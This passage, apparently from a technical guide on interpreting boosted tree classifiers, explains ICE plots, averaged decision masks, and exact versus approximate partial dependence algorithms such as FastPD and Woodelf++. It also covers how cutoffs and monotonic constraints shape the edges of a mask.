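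The same thing happens in trained models. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, the preprint of their 2015 article on ICE plots, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) simulated 1,000 cases with three features. The outcome fell by 5 for each unit increase in $x_2$ when $x_3$ was negative and rose by 5 otherwise, and $x_3$ was equally likely to be negative or positive. They fitted a boosted model and plotted its partial dependence on $x_2$. The line was nearly flat, although a scatterplot of the raw data made the relationship obvious.

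Liu and colleagues give a formula that shows when this occurs. If the model is

$$F(x) = a + b\,x_1 + c\,x_2 + d\,x_1 x_2$$

the partial dependence on $x_1$ is a straight line with slope $b + d\,m$, where $m$ is the mean of $x_2$ in the background data. With $b = -2$, $d = 1$ and a mean of 2, the slope is zero, even though the prediction rises with $x_1$ for every row whose $x_2$ is above 2. In background data with a mean of 3, the same model has a slope of 1.

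An averaged mask therefore depends on both the model and the dataset. Suppose $x_2$ is low in 80% of the background rows for the three-tree model, and $x_3$ is low in 90%. The mean scores along $x_1$ become −0.5, 1.5 and −0.1, and the mask is positive only between 4 and 6. It has gained a second edge, although the model hasn't changed. Small samples also add noise. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, drew ten partial dependence curves for one random forest, each from a different sample of 100 rows, and the curves varied visibly. Where the average is close to the cutoff, such variation can move or remove an edge.

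One remedy is to plot the interacting feature too. Friedman recommends choosing pairs of influential features that interact strongly, since averaging preserves an interaction between two plotted features. In the three-tree model with equally common groups, a mask over $x_1$ and $x_3$ averages only over $x_2$. When $x_3$ is low, the shares classed positive along $x_1$ are 50%, 100% and 50%, and when it is high they are 0%, 50% and 100%. The mask therefore shows the change at $x_1 = 6$ again, as a fall when $x_3$ is low and a rise when it is high. But the analyst has to know which second feature to plot, and with 42 features there are 41 candidates.

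### Curves for single rows

The more general remedy is to use an ICE plot, which draws a separate curve for each row, before averaging. Friedman had already suggested comparing the average with the curves of a few randomly selected rows. In Goldstein and colleagues' simulation, the average is flat, but the ICE plot shows one group of lines rising and another falling.

Goldstein and colleagues found a practically important case in data from a clinical trial for depression. They modelled symptom severity after 15 weeks for 156 patients, who had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The partial dependence on treatment was flat, which suggests that the choice makes no difference, but the curves for individual patients crossed. Depending on the patient, switching from therapy to the drug changed the predicted result by from −3 to +3 points on the symptom scale, nearly 20% of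 the observed range. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with the drug.

Flexible models can also produce crossing curves from noise. To check for this, Goldstein and colleagues fitted a model without any interaction between treatment and the other features, used it to generate 19 artificial datasets, and made the same plot for each. The real plot stood out clearly among the 20, which corresponds to a significance level of 0.05. This is fair evidence that the treatment interacts with at least one other feature, but it doesn't confirm that the feature is marriage. In a second test, on the effect of acidity on wine ratings, the real plot was much harder to pick out.

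When the curves start at very different heights, differences in shape are hard to see. Centred ICE plots deal with this by subtracting from each curve its own value at a chosen point $x^*$, usually the lowest or highest value of the feature:

$$F_{\text{cent}}^{(i)}(x_j) = F\left(x_j,\; x_{-j}^{(i)}\right) - F\left(x^*,\; x_{-j}^{(i)}\right)$$

In the three-tree model, centring at the low end of $x_1$ reduces the four curves to two. Across the three intervals, the curve is 0, 2, 0 for rows with low $x_3$ and 0, 2, 4 for rows with high $x_3$, which makes the interaction with $x_3$ clear. Centred curves help explain why an averaged mask is misleading, but the uncentred curves are still needed to see what the model decides, because centring removes the level of each curve and with it the position of the cutoff.

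If a feature doesn't interact with the others, its ICE curves are parallel on the score scale but usually not on the probability scale. Raising the score from −3 to −2 raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.12, while raising it from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73. Scikit-learn's ICE plots show probabilities by default, so curves that aren't parallel in those plots don't prove an interaction. Goldstein and colleagues used centred log-odds when they plotted a random forest that predicts diabetes from seven measurements. On average, the predicted log-odds rose with skin thickness, a proxy for obesity, but the curve was flat for many people with thick skin folds and rose much more than the average for others.

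### Finding the groups

With thousands of rows, the curves need to be sorted into groups. Molnar and colleagues recommend averaging the rising and falling curves separately. *VINE* (Britton, 2019) automates this. For each feature, it clusters the ICE curves by slope, describes each cluster with a one-split decision tree, such as "working day = 0", and merges clusters whose descriptions are nearly the same. The plot shows the overall average and one average curve per cluster. Britton first tried clustering the curves by height, but the groups looked plainly wrong.

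In Britton's example, a boosted model predicts hourly bicycle rentals. The partial dependence on the hour of day has peaks at the morning and evening rush hours. VINE separates a cluster for weekends and holidays, when predicted rentals climb more steadily, with much weaker peaks. An analyst can see this difference without first suspecting that working days matter.

Britton tested VINE on three regression datasets. In 60% to 66% of the cluster descriptions, the splitting feature was among the three that interact most strongly with the plotted feature according to a standard measure, compared with 23% to 30% for randomly chosen features. Some clusters came from impossible rows, such as days in December with the season set to spring. The calculation compares all pairs of curves, so it takes at least several minutes for more than 50,000 rows.

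Britton expects the method to work for classifiers too, but clustering by slope isn't ideal for masks because it can group rows whose curves have the same shape at different heights, even when their decisions differ. In the three-tree model, it would find two groups, which the split "$x_3$ at most 5" separates perfectly. Within the low-$x_3$ group, though, the decision is positive everywhere when $x_2$ is high and only between 4 and 6 when $x_2$ is low. An analyst interested in decisions could instead group the rows by their sequence of colours along the axis, which gives all four patterns.

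### Showing the share instead of one colour

Any averaged mask can be improved simply by replacing its two colours with a scale from 0% to 100% that shows the share of background rows the model classes as positive at each point. The lender's mask along income would then show 0% below 30, 50% from 30 to 50, and 100% above 50, so the second threshold reappears. Readers can also distinguish a point where nearly all cases get the same decision from one where the cases are split almost evenly. This version works for two plotted features, for which scikit-learn doesn't offer ICE plots. For several classes, the equivalent is one panel per class.

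Shares can still hide a change when equal numbers of rows switch in opposite directions. In the three-tree model, the share is 75% on both sides of 6, although half of the rows change class there. Counting the switches in each direction shows the change. At 4, half of the rows turn positive and none turn negative, while at 6, a quarter switch each way. Identifying which rows switched still requires the individual curves. Shares also ignore how far each row is from the cutoff, so a row with a score of 0.01 counts as much as one with a score of 5.

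The calculation requires each row's score at every cell, so a mask with 5,000 cells and 10,000 background rows takes 50 million evaluations. The fast method for tree ensembles can't replace these evaluations because it returns only the average score.

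## Computing averaged masks for large tree ensembles

Fifty million evaluations is a lot for one picture, and real background data can have far more than 10,000 rows. Faster methods exist because a tree's output depends on only a few tests, so many rows and grid points share the same calculation. Some of these methods return exactly the same average as the slow calculation, but scikit-learn's default method for boosted models does not, and its error can change the colours of a mask.

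### Brute force

The brute-force method computes partial dependence directly from its definition, by running the model on every background row at every grid point. With $k$ grid points, $n$ rows and $T$ trees of depth $D$, this takes on the order of $k \times n \times T \times D$ split tests.

Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026) timed scikit-learn's brute-force method in *WOODELF++*, using a fraud-detection dataset with 472,432 rows and 397 features and a model of 100 trees with a maximum depth of 6. Evaluating ten feature pairs, each on a grid of only 5 by 5 values, took 382 seconds, or about 1.5 seconds per grid point. At that rate, a mask with 5,000 cells would take about two hours, and one with the maximum of 65,025 cells would take more than a day.

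The advantage of brute force is that it works with any model and produces every row's output along the way. Mean probabilities, shares of rows classed positive and ICE curves all require those outputs. The faster methods average each tree separately and add up the results. That works for a boosted model's score, which is a sum of tree outputs, but not for its probability, because the logistic function applies only after the sum. (A random forest's probability is itself an average over trees, so for forests these methods could give the mean probability.)

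### Friedman's weighted traversal

Friedman's 2001 paper also included a shortcut that needs no background data. Its inputs are the grid points and the trees, along with a record of how many training cases went each way at every split. The blog post *Partial Dependence Trees* quotes Friedman's instructions, which amount to four steps for each tree and grid point:

1. Start at the root with a weight of 1.
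2. At a split on a plotted feature, follow the branch that matches the grid value and keep the weight as it is.
3. At a split on any other feature, follow both branches, and multiply the weight on each by the fraction of training cases that took it.
4. Multiply the value of each leaf reached by its weight, and add up the results.

For example, suppose the lender's model was trained on the four applicants with debts of 5, 8, 12 and 20. At an income of 40, the first tree contributes 0.6. The second tree splits on debt first, so the traversal follows both branches with a weight of one half each. The low-debt leaf holds 0.5 and the other branch leads to −0.7, so the weighted average is −0.1. With the constant of −0.4, the total is 0.1, the same as by brute force.

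The number of steps in the tree traversal doesn't depend on the number of rows. A tree with 31 leaves has 61 nodes, so 100 such trees take at most 6,100 steps per grid point. Brute force with 10,000 rows takes about 5 million steps per grid point, assuming each row goes through five tests per tree. On the fraud data, scikit-learn's traversal computed partial dependence at five values of every feature in 3.3 seconds, while brute force took 58.5 minutes.

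The traversal takes its weights from the training counts, so the user can't choose the background data. According to scikit-learn's user guide, which calls this method `recursion`, the dataset passed to the function supplies only the grid values. An analyst who passes in only one region's applicants to get a mask for that region still gets an average over all the training data.

### Identical models, different masks

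The traversal's more serious flaw is that its result depends on the order of the splits. Suppose a model has two features, $a$ and $b$, and outputs 1 if both are high and 0 otherwise. In the data, both features are low in 40% of rows, both are high in another 40%, and each of the two mixed combinations makes up 10%.

Brute force sets $a$ to high in every row. The output is then 1 for the rows where $b$ is high, which are half of the data, so the partial dependence at high $a$ is 0.5. A tree can represent this model in two ways:

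- If the tree splits on $a$ first, the traversal follows the high-$a$ branch and then meets the split on $b$. Of the training cases in that branch, 80% have high $b$ (40 out of 50), so the result is 0.8.
- If the tree splits on $b$ first, the traversal gives each branch a weight of 0.5. Only the high-$b$ branch leads to an output of 1 when $a$ is high, so the result is 0.5.

Both trees make the same prediction for every possible case, but with a cutoff of 0.6, the mask at high $a$ is positive for the tree that splits on $a$ first and negative for the other.

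The same thing can happen with scores and the usual cutoff of 0. In *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025) constructed two trees with identical leaves for a dataset of 2,500 rows. At one value of the first feature, the correct average is −0.5, but the traversal gives 5 for one tree and −0.5 for the other. They prove that more data doesn't fix this, because the wrong answer converges to 5 as the dataset grows.

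In the tree that splits on $a$ first, 0.8 is a conditional average, taken only over the rows that really have high $a$. Friedman rejected this kind of average because it picks up associations between features. Scikit-learn's traversal gives the correct partial dependence whenever no split on an unplotted feature lies below a split on a plotted one, as in the tree that splits on $b$ first. *Partial Dependence Trees* therefore goes too far in concluding that the traversal computes the conditional average in general.

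The post's own example shows both outcomes. It uses a tree of depth two that predicts whether passengers on the *Titanic* survived, based on whether they were adult men and whether they travelled first class. For travelling first class, the traversal and brute force agree to every printed digit. For being an adult man, they differ slightly:

| Partial dependence of survival | Brute force | Traversal |
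|---|---|---|
| Not an adult man | 0.707 | 0.718 |
| Adult man | 0.169 | 0.164 |

One would expect this pattern if the tree splits on adult man first. The differences are too small to change a mask unless the cutoff lies between the two values.

A boosted model contains many trees with different split orders, so the traversal usually returns a mixture of the partial dependence and the average among rows with high $a$. If half of the output in the example came from each kind of tree, the result would be 0.65, which matches neither quantity. Two versions of a model could make the same predictions but produce different masks, so a changed mask doesn't prove that the predictions have changed.

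Scikit-learn's user guide warns that the two methods will probably give different results when features are correlated, because they treat unlikely combinations, such as low $b$ with high $a$, differently. Brute force weights these combinations as if the features were independent. The traversal gives them less weight, but only in trees that happen to split in the right order, so it isn't a reliable way to avoid extrapolation.

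### FastPD

FastPD, the algorithm that Liu and colleagues propose, is nearly as simple as the traversal but returns exactly the same average as brute force. It relies on a different way of writing the partial dependence of a tree. If $S$ is the set of plotted features and $c_j$ is the value in leaf $j$, then

$$\bar F_S(x_S) = \sum_j c_j \cdot \mathbb{1}\left[x_S \text{ passes leaf } j\text{'s tests on } S\right] \cdot \frac{n_j(S)}{n}$$

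The middle factor is 1 if the plotted values pass the leaf's tests and 0 if they don't. The count $n_j(S)$ is the number of background rows that pass the leaf's tests on all the other features. It depends on which features are plotted, but not on their values, so we can compute it once and reuse it for the entire grid.

FastPD therefore has two steps. In the first, called augmentation, the background rows go through each tree. For every leaf and every subset of the features tested on the way to it, the algorithm lists the rows that would reach the leaf if it ignored the tests on that subset. With 100 rows from the example, the lists for the leaf that outputs 1 have these lengths:

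| Tests ignored | Rows that reach the leaf |
|---|---|
| none | 40 |
| those on $a$ | 50 |
| those on $b$ | 50 |
| those on $a$ and $b$ | 100 |

The second step, evaluation, follows the same branches as Friedman's traversal but takes the weight of each leaf from the lists. For a mask over $a$, the relevant list contains 50 of the 100 rows, so the partial dependence at high $a$ is 0.5. The order of the splits doesn't matter, because the same rows pass the leaf's tests in any order. If a tree tests none of the plotted features, its contribution is the same everywhere in the mask, and FastPD calculates it only once.

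*Partial Dependence Trees* outlines a similar fix, in which each training row follows the branch its value matches at splits on unplotted features and both branches at splits on plotted ones. Counting the rows that reach each leaf gives the correct weights for one choice of plotted features, while FastPD stores the counts for all choices together.

For $n_b$ background rows and $n_e$ grid points, the cost is at most on the order of

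$$2^{D+F}\,(n_b + n_e)$$

per tree, where $D$ is the tree's depth and $F$ is the number of features it uses. This covers every possible set of plotted features. Brute force multiplies the number of rows by the number of grid points, whereas FastPD adds them. The exponential factor is the weakness: FastPD suits the shallow trees typical of boosting, but it needs a lot of time and memory for deep ones. Storing only the lengths of the lists after the first step reduces the memory.

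Liu and colleagues timed the methods on an XGBoost model with 20 trees of depth 5 and seven features. They used 8,000 rows both as background data and as evaluation points, and computed the partial dependence for every set of features. Brute force took almost four hours and FastPD took 1.26 seconds. The programs aren't strictly comparable, since the brute-force version was a simple Python script and FastPD ran in R with compiled C++ code. But the method itself, rather than the language, made brute force take 63 times as long with 8,000 rows as with 1,000.

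### How often the difference matters

Liu and colleagues also measured the traversal's error on 96 public regression and classification datasets. They tuned an XGBoost model for each dataset and divided its output into components, each belonging to one feature or combination of features. They measured a component's importance by its average absolute size. They then compared the importance of the leading components with the values FastPD gave using all available background rows.

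The traversal was off by more than 30% on 33 of the 96 datasets, even though its weights came from all the training cases. FastPD, an exact method, was off by that much on 18 datasets with a random sample of 50 background rows, and on 9 with 100. These figures show that the problem is common in ordinary data, not just in invented trees. They don't measure how many masks would change, because a large error in a component far from the cutoff doesn't change the colours, while a small error near the cutoff can move an edge.

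One of their examples uses the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They plotted the part of the model's output that depends jointly on age and the person's relationship within the household. FastPD estimates this part as slightly positive for husbands of prime working age, and close to zero or slightly negative for wives. The traversal estimates it as zero for both. Someone relying on the traversal would wrongly conclude that age affects the model's predictions for husbands and wives in the same way over those years. The effect is small, though, and the comparison doesn't show whether any predicted class depends on it.

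The size of the error depends on how strongly the features are correlated. In simulations with two features with a correlation of 0.3, Liu and colleagues computed SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the features and can be built from partial dependence. FastPD's errors shrank as the data grew from 500 to 5,000 rows, but the traversal's errors didn't. With uncorrelated features, the traversal was reliable but still less accurate than FastPD, because the fractions at a split deep in a tree come only from the cases that reached that split.

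### How many background rows are enough

Judging by the benchmark, a simple way to compute a single mask is to use brute force on a random sample of the background data. If the rows' outputs at a grid point have a standard deviation of $s$, the average of $n$ randomly chosen rows has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$. With $s = 1$ on the score scale and $n = 100$, the standard error is 0.1, so the colour is uncertain wherever the average lies within about 0.2 of the cutoff.

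In the example with $a$ and $b$, the correct average is 0.5 and the cutoff is 0.6. A random sample of 50 rows gives the wrong colour at high $a$ about 6% of the time. This falls to about 2% with 100 rows and 0.2% with 200. The traversal on the tree that splits on $a$ first gives the wrong colour no matter how much data there is.

All the cells in a mask are normally averaged over the same sample, so their errors are related. If the plotted features don't interact with the others, sampling error shifts every cell's average by the same amount. The steps between cells then have the right heights and the curve can look right, but it is too high or too low relative to the cutoff, so edges in the mask may appear, move or vanish.

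Liu and colleagues recommend using all the data if possible, and otherwise checking whether the results from about 100 rows closely match those from about 200. For a mask, this means comparing the cells' colours. Cells that change colour between two separate samples are too close to the cutoff to call, and a third colour could mark them as undecided. The Python package shap, which calculates SHAP values, uses at most 100 background rows, but Liu and colleagues found that accurate estimates may need more.

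Sampling also makes the more informative versions of the mask practical to compute. The share of rows classed positive has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points with 100 rows and 2.5 with 400. A mask with 5,000 cells and 400 rows takes 2 million evaluations. At the speed Wettenstein and colleagues measured for scikit-learn, this would take six or seven seconds, provided the rows go to the model in large batches.

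### Woodelf++

Woodelf++, which Wettenstein and colleagues published in May 2026, is faster than FastPD on large datasets and also returns exact averages. For each root-to-leaf path in a tree, it works out which features must take their plotted values, instead of a background row's own, for that row to reach the leaf.

At a grid point where $a$ and $b$ are both high, the rows in the example differ in which plotted values they need to reach the leaf that outputs 1. Rows with both features high (40%) need neither, rows with both low (40%) need both, rows with only $b$ high (10%) need the plotted value of $a$, and rows with only $a$ high (10%) need that of $b$. Woodelf++ stores these four conditions with their weights. To compute the partial dependence on $a$, it sets only $a$ to its plotted value and adds the weights of the conditions that hold, which gives 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The same stored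 conditions give 0.5 for $b$ alone and 1 for a mask over both features.

For each path, we only need to know which of its tests each background row passes. A path with six tests has at most 64 combinations of passes and failures, so even half a million rows reduce to at most 64 counts per path. After one scan of the data to get these counts, evaluating extra grid points takes very little computation.

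The algorithm can also compute masks for all pairs of features at once. With five values per feature, each pair needs 25 combinations, and the 397 features of the fraud data form 78,606 pairs. Woodelf++ numbers the features in binary, which takes nine digits, and builds a table with one block of 25 rows for each digit, or 225 rows in total. Within a block, features with a 0 in that position change value every row, and those with a 1 change every five rows. Any two features differ in at least one digit, so some block contains all 25 of their combinations.

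Wettenstein and colleagues compared running times on the fraud data, using scikit-learn's histogram-based booster for regression with 100 trees and a maximum depth of 6. A two-class classifier also has one tree per round, so its times for average scores should be similar. The table gives the times for all features or all pairs on an ordinary processor, without a graphics card:

| Task | scikit-learn, brute force | FastPD | Woodelf++ |
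|---|---|---|---|
| 5 values per feature | 58.5 minutes | 99 seconds | 14.5 seconds |
| 10 values per feature | 112.4 minutes | 99 seconds | 15.2 seconds |
| 100 values per feature | 19 hours (estimate) | 99 seconds | 14.8 seconds |
| Every split threshold | 59.3 minutes | 98 seconds | 11.8 seconds |
| All pairs, 5 by 5 values | 35 days (estimate) | 130 seconds | 19 seconds |

The 19-hour estimate is ten times the measured time for 10 values, and the 35-day estimate is extrapolated from the ten pairs that took 382 seconds. Both are reasonable because the running time of brute force grows in proportion to the number of grid points and pairs. On a second dataset, with 4.9 million network connection records and 127 features, scikit-learn would take an estimated 17 hours to compute 100 values per feature. FastPD took 519 seconds and Woodelf++ took 96.

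The gains are smaller on small datasets. On the California house price data, with 16,512 rows and eight features, brute force took 2.3 seconds for five values per feature and Woodelf++ took 1.7 seconds. With 100 values, the times were 38.6 and 1.6 seconds. On a diabetes dataset with 353 rows, brute force was faster for five values. Scikit-learn's traversal was the fastest method on the housing data at 0.03 seconds, but it saved less than two seconds over Woodelf++, which gives an exact answer.

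Woodelf++ is also slow on deep trees, since its running time roughly doubles with each additional level. On the fraud data, with five values per feature, it took 11 seconds at depth 6 and 142 seconds at depth 10. If the doubling continued, it would take about 40 hours at depth 20. So brute force on a sample is more practical for a random forest with fully grown trees.

### Full partial dependence plots

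Woodelf++ is fast enough to make it practical to use the split thresholds as the grid instead of evenly spaced points. Wettenstein and colleagues call the result a full partial dependence plot. It averages over all the background data for each cell of this exact grid, and each extra cell used to take a lot of computation.

In the fraud data, for example, the plot for transaction amount gets closer to the true staircase as the number of evenly spaced points rises from 5 to 20 to 100, but even 100 points don't put the steps in exactly the right places. The full plot reproduces the staircase with 66 points, one for each split threshold.

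Narrow effects are the best reason to use this method. Wettenstein and colleagues give the example of a form with a default salary of 60,000. A fraud model might learn that people who leave the default unchanged are more likely to be fraudsters. The score would then jump only at that value, and even a grid of 1,000 points could miss it. A mask computed on that grid could omit a thin band where the decision is the opposite of the one around it.

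For a histogram-based model, the exact grid can also be faster to compute than an evenly spaced one. Brute force took about an hour to cover every threshold in the fraud data, compared with an estimated 19 hours for 100 evenly spaced values per feature. Binning limits each feature to at most 254 thresholds, and many of the 397 features are yes-or-no columns that need only one. The housing data have fewer features and nearly all are continuous, so the exact grid took longer there, at 63 seconds compared with 39 for 100 evenly spaced values.

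Evaluating the model only at the thresholds misses one of the two outermost intervals, so computing a mask also requires evaluating the model at a point in that interval.

### Current defaults

Scikit-learn still uses the weighted traversal by default for its boosted classifiers. According to the reference page for scikit-learn's *partial_dependence*, the `auto` setting chooses `recursion` wherever the model supports it and brute force otherwise. The release notes for scikit-learn 1.9 list no change to this. The function doesn't support `recursion` for models from other libraries, such as XGBoost and LightGBM, so it uses brute force for them.

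| Tool | Model | Default method |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | its own boosted classifiers | weighted traversal |
| scikit-learn | random forest classifiers, XGBoost, LightGBM | brute force |
| gbm (R) | gbm models | weighted traversal |
| pdp (R) | gbm models | weighted traversal |
| pdp (R) | all other models | brute force |
| Woodelf++ | tree ensembles | exact if the user supplies background data, otherwise weighted traversal |

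XGBoost and LightGBM both compute SHAP values with a version of the TreeSHAP algorithm that relies on the traversal's approximation, so these values can also depend on the order of the splits. FastPD is available in the R package glex.

Version 1.10 of scikit-learn, still in development, fixes a bug in the traversal that has produced wrong values when a plotted feature was categorical. The `auto` setting will use brute force for such features, and requesting `recursion` will raise an error. Users of earlier versions can avoid the bug by choosing brute force when they plot a categorical feature.

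Scikit-learn's brute-force method averages probabilities by default, so getting exact average scores requires setting `response_method='decision_function'` as well as `method='brute'`. Passing a few hundred randomly chosen rows as the dataset keeps the computation modest.

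## What a mask shows about thresholds

An edge in a decision mask, where the colour changes, marks where the model's total score crosses the cutoff. A boosted model has many split thresholds, and most of them change the score only a little. Most therefore produce no edge in a mask, and there may be nothing special about the one that coincides with an edge. An edge at an income of 40,000 dollars doesn't mean that the model has learned a rule such as "grant loans above an income of 40,000 dollars", because a boosted model has no such rules.

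### Many small steps or one large one

Suppose that in one slice, a lender's model has a split threshold at every thousand dollars of income from 21,000 to 60,000. Each of these 40 steps raises the score by 0.1, from −1.95 to 2.05. The score first exceeds 0 at the twentieth step, so the mask has an edge at 40,000. But that step is no larger than the others, and it raises the predicted probability of repayment only from 0.49 to 0.51. A second model with a single split at 40,000 that raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.89 would have the same mask.

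The difference matters as soon as something else changes. For an applicant whose other features add 0.5 to the score, the edge moves to 35,000 in the first model and stays at 40,000 in the second. On a gradual slope, a change of $\Delta F$ in the score moves the edge by roughly

$$\Delta x \approx -\frac{\Delta F}{\text{slope}}$$

where the slope is the average rise in the score per unit of the feature near the edge, here 0.1 per thousand dollars. The simplest safeguard is to plot the score underneath the mask, which shows whether the edge is a cliff or just a point on a ramp.

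Large steps in the score can also leave no edge in the mask. In the slice of the three-tree model with $x_2$ and $x_3$ both high, the scores along $x_1$ are −1.5, 0.5 and 2.5. The steps at 4 and 6 are equally large, but the mask has an edge only at 4, because the score is already above 0 before the step at 6.

### The effect of the cutoff

Raising the cutoff in that slice from a score of 0 to a score of 1 (a probability of 0.73) moves the edge from 4 to 6, although the model is exactly the same. Any cutoff from −1.5 up to 0.5 puts the edge at 4, and any cutoff from 0.5 up to 2.5 puts it at 6. The edge jumps from one split threshold to the next and can't stop in between. Two of the model's four slices change:

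| Reference point | Positive at cutoff 0 | Positive at cutoff 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ high, $x_3$ low | everywhere | between 4 and 6 |
| $x_2$ high, $x_3$ high | above 4 | above 6 |
| $x_2$ low, $x_3$ low | between 4 and 6 | between 4 and 6 |
| $x_2$ low, $x_3$ high | above 6 | above 6 |

In the first row, a feature that seemed irrelevant turns out to matter, so anyone who reports an edge should also report the cutoff.

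The usual cutoff of 0.5 is often a poor choice. A page of the user guide, scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, describes the fixed defaults as "most certainly not ideal for most use cases". If only 2% of cases are positive, a case with ten times the average risk still has a probability of just 0.2, and a mask at 0.5 may have a single colour even though the model separates the classes well. When the two kinds of error have known costs, the cutoff that minimises the expected cost is

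$$p^* = \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a false alarm} + \text{cost of a missed positive}}$$

Scikit-learn's example optimises a gradient-boosted classifier for an insurance company's business and finds a best cutoff of about 0.02, or about −3.9 on the score scale. By the formula, this cutoff would be right if a missed positive cost 49 times as much as a false alarm.

The guide warns against choosing the cutoff on the same data that trained the classifier, because this risks overfitting. Its tool, `TunedThresholdClassifierCV`, chooses the cutoff by cross-validation instead. The tuned cutoff applies only to the wrapper's predictions, not to those of the model inside it, so a mask has the right colours only if the wrapper makes the predictions.

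Some analysts instead give the rare class extra weight in training. Giving each positive case a weight of 49 multiplies the predicted odds by about 49, which adds about 3.9 to the score. A mask of the weighted model at a cutoff of 0 should look much like a mask of the unweighted model at a cutoff of −3.9. However, the weighted model's predicted probabilities are far too high.

Probabilities can also be wrong because the model is applied to a new population. *Targeted cystatin C testing for large negative eGFR discordance in adults* tested an XGBoost model that predicts which people with diabetes have a large discrepancy between two estimates of kidney function. The discrepancy occurred in 18.3% of the development cohort but only 6.9% of an external one. The model still ranked the external patients fairly well, but its probabilities were too high on average. If the cohorts differed only in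 this frequency, every score would be about 1.1 too high, and the correct cutoff would be higher by the same amount. In the three-tree slice above, that increase would move the edge from 4 to 6.

A cutoff can work reasonably well in a new cohort, though. *Development and external validation of an explainable machine learning model* used XGBoost to predict deaths among intensive care patients with heart failure. The cutoff of 0.157 came from the development cohort, where it maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity. In the external cohort, it flagged 28 of the 36 patients who died and 58 of the 278 who survived. The estimate of its sensitivity is rough because so few patients died.

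### Bands, spikes and default values

Masks are good at revealing bands, where the decision changes and then changes back as a feature's value increases. An analyst who expects a single threshold will notice a band at once, whereas overall accuracy barely changes if few cases fall inside it. Some bands reflect real patterns; for example, both very low and very high blood pressure are dangerous. Others come from a handful of unusual training cases, so it helps to count the cases inside the band.

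Overfitting produces narrower stripes. In their paper on pitfalls, Molnar and colleagues fitted a random forest to simulated data with three features. Its error was much higher on test data than on training data, where it was low, and its partial dependence curves were noisy, especially near the ends of each feature's range. Each wiggle can add two edges to the mask if the curve runs close to the cutoff. The mask doesn't show the same noise in a curve far from the cutoff, so a clean mask is no evidence that a model isn't overfitted.

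Default values and codes for unknown values also leave recognisable marks. The default salary of 60,000 in the earlier fraud example would appear as a thin stripe. Suppose a lender's database records an unknown age as 999, and the oldest real applicant is 90. If the model treats unknown ages differently, it may split at the midpoint between 90 and 999, which gives the mask an edge at 544.5. Most people would see that this edge comes from the code, but a code of 0 or −1 is easier to miss because it lies next to real values.

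For many users, the most important discovery is an edge that runs in the wrong direction. A lender who has to explain refusals expects that more debt never helps an applicant. In *Monotone models*, a discussion that the user Garve started on the InterpretML library's GitHub page, a participant from a regulated industry describes a model with a U-shaped effect of debt. With such a model, the lender might have to tell an applicant that their debt is both too high and too low.

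### Monotonic constraints

A monotonic constraint prevents this. If the constraint on a feature is increasing, the score can't fall when that feature rises and all the others stay the same. *Monotonic*, from the documentation of Google's decision-forest library YDF, gives the example of a model that must predict higher incomes for older people and for people who work longer hours, "all other features being constant". A slice also varies one feature and holds the others constant, so in a two-class model, every slice along a constrained feature has at most one edge, whatever the reference point. The same is true of averaged masks, because an average of curves that never fall can't fall either.

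The training algorithm enforces the constraint tree by tree. It rejects any split on the feature that would give the lower branch a higher output than the upper one. Splits further down could still break the rule, so the outputs in each branch also need limits. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (2020) describes how LightGBM set these limits at the time. If the two branches have outputs of 0.2 and 0.6, the midpoint of 0.4 becomes a ceiling for everything below the first branch and a floor for everything below the second. That is stricter than necessary, since a leaf of 0.5 in the lower branch doesn't break the rule if the leaves in the upper branch stay higher. The paper's own method, which gave better results, starts with a ceiling of 0.6 for the lower branch and a floor of 0.2 for the upper one. After each split, it checks the other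 leaves and updates their limits.

The constraints usually reduce accuracy only slightly. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, trained XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost models with and without them on five public credit datasets, then compared AUC and Brier scores. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better. The table gives averages over the three libraries.

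| Dataset | Training cases | Constrained features | Relative loss of AUC | Relative rise in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

Koklev concludes that constraints barely reduce performance on large datasets and reduce it most on smaller ones with many constrained features. With only five datasets, it's hard to tell whether dataset size or the number of constrained features matters more. The Polish result is a warning for anyone drawing masks, because less accurate probabilities can put a mask's edges in the wrong place even when the ranking of cases is barely worse.

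Correlated features are a bigger problem than accuracy. In the GitHub discussion, Rich Caruana of InterpretML describes a dataset with two copies of the same feature, only one of which is constrained. The model can satisfy the constraint on the first copy and use the second to undo its effect. A slice along the constrained copy then looks correct, but real cases differ on both copies at once, so their predictions may go against the constraint. Masks are therefore also worth drawing along features closely correlated with a constrained one.

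For this reason, InterpretML's maintainers almost always recommend training without constraints and editing the model afterwards, except when the relationship is certain to be monotonic, as in some physical systems. Their models add up separate curves for individual features, and isotonic regression replaces a curve with the closest one that never falls. Garve objects that this changes the model's output after training, and that correlated features cause problems with or without constraints. The dispute matters little in practice for ordinary boosted trees, because their features interact and so have no separate curves to edit.

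A constraint can also erase something real. The gallery example scikit-learn's *Monotonic Constraints* fits boosted models to 1,000 artificial cases in which the outcome depends on the first feature through

$$5x + \sin(10\pi x)$$

The unconstrained model follows the waves, while the constrained one follows the overall trend. This example uses regression, but applying a cutoff of 0 to the averaged curve turns it into a mask. The true function would give three edges, at about 0.41, 0.50 and 0.59, but the constrained model can have only one. The noise in these data is a hundredth of the height of the waves, so the extra edges are correct and the constraint removes them. Constraints make sense when there is outside knowledge of the direction of the effect, not merely because a mask looks untidy.

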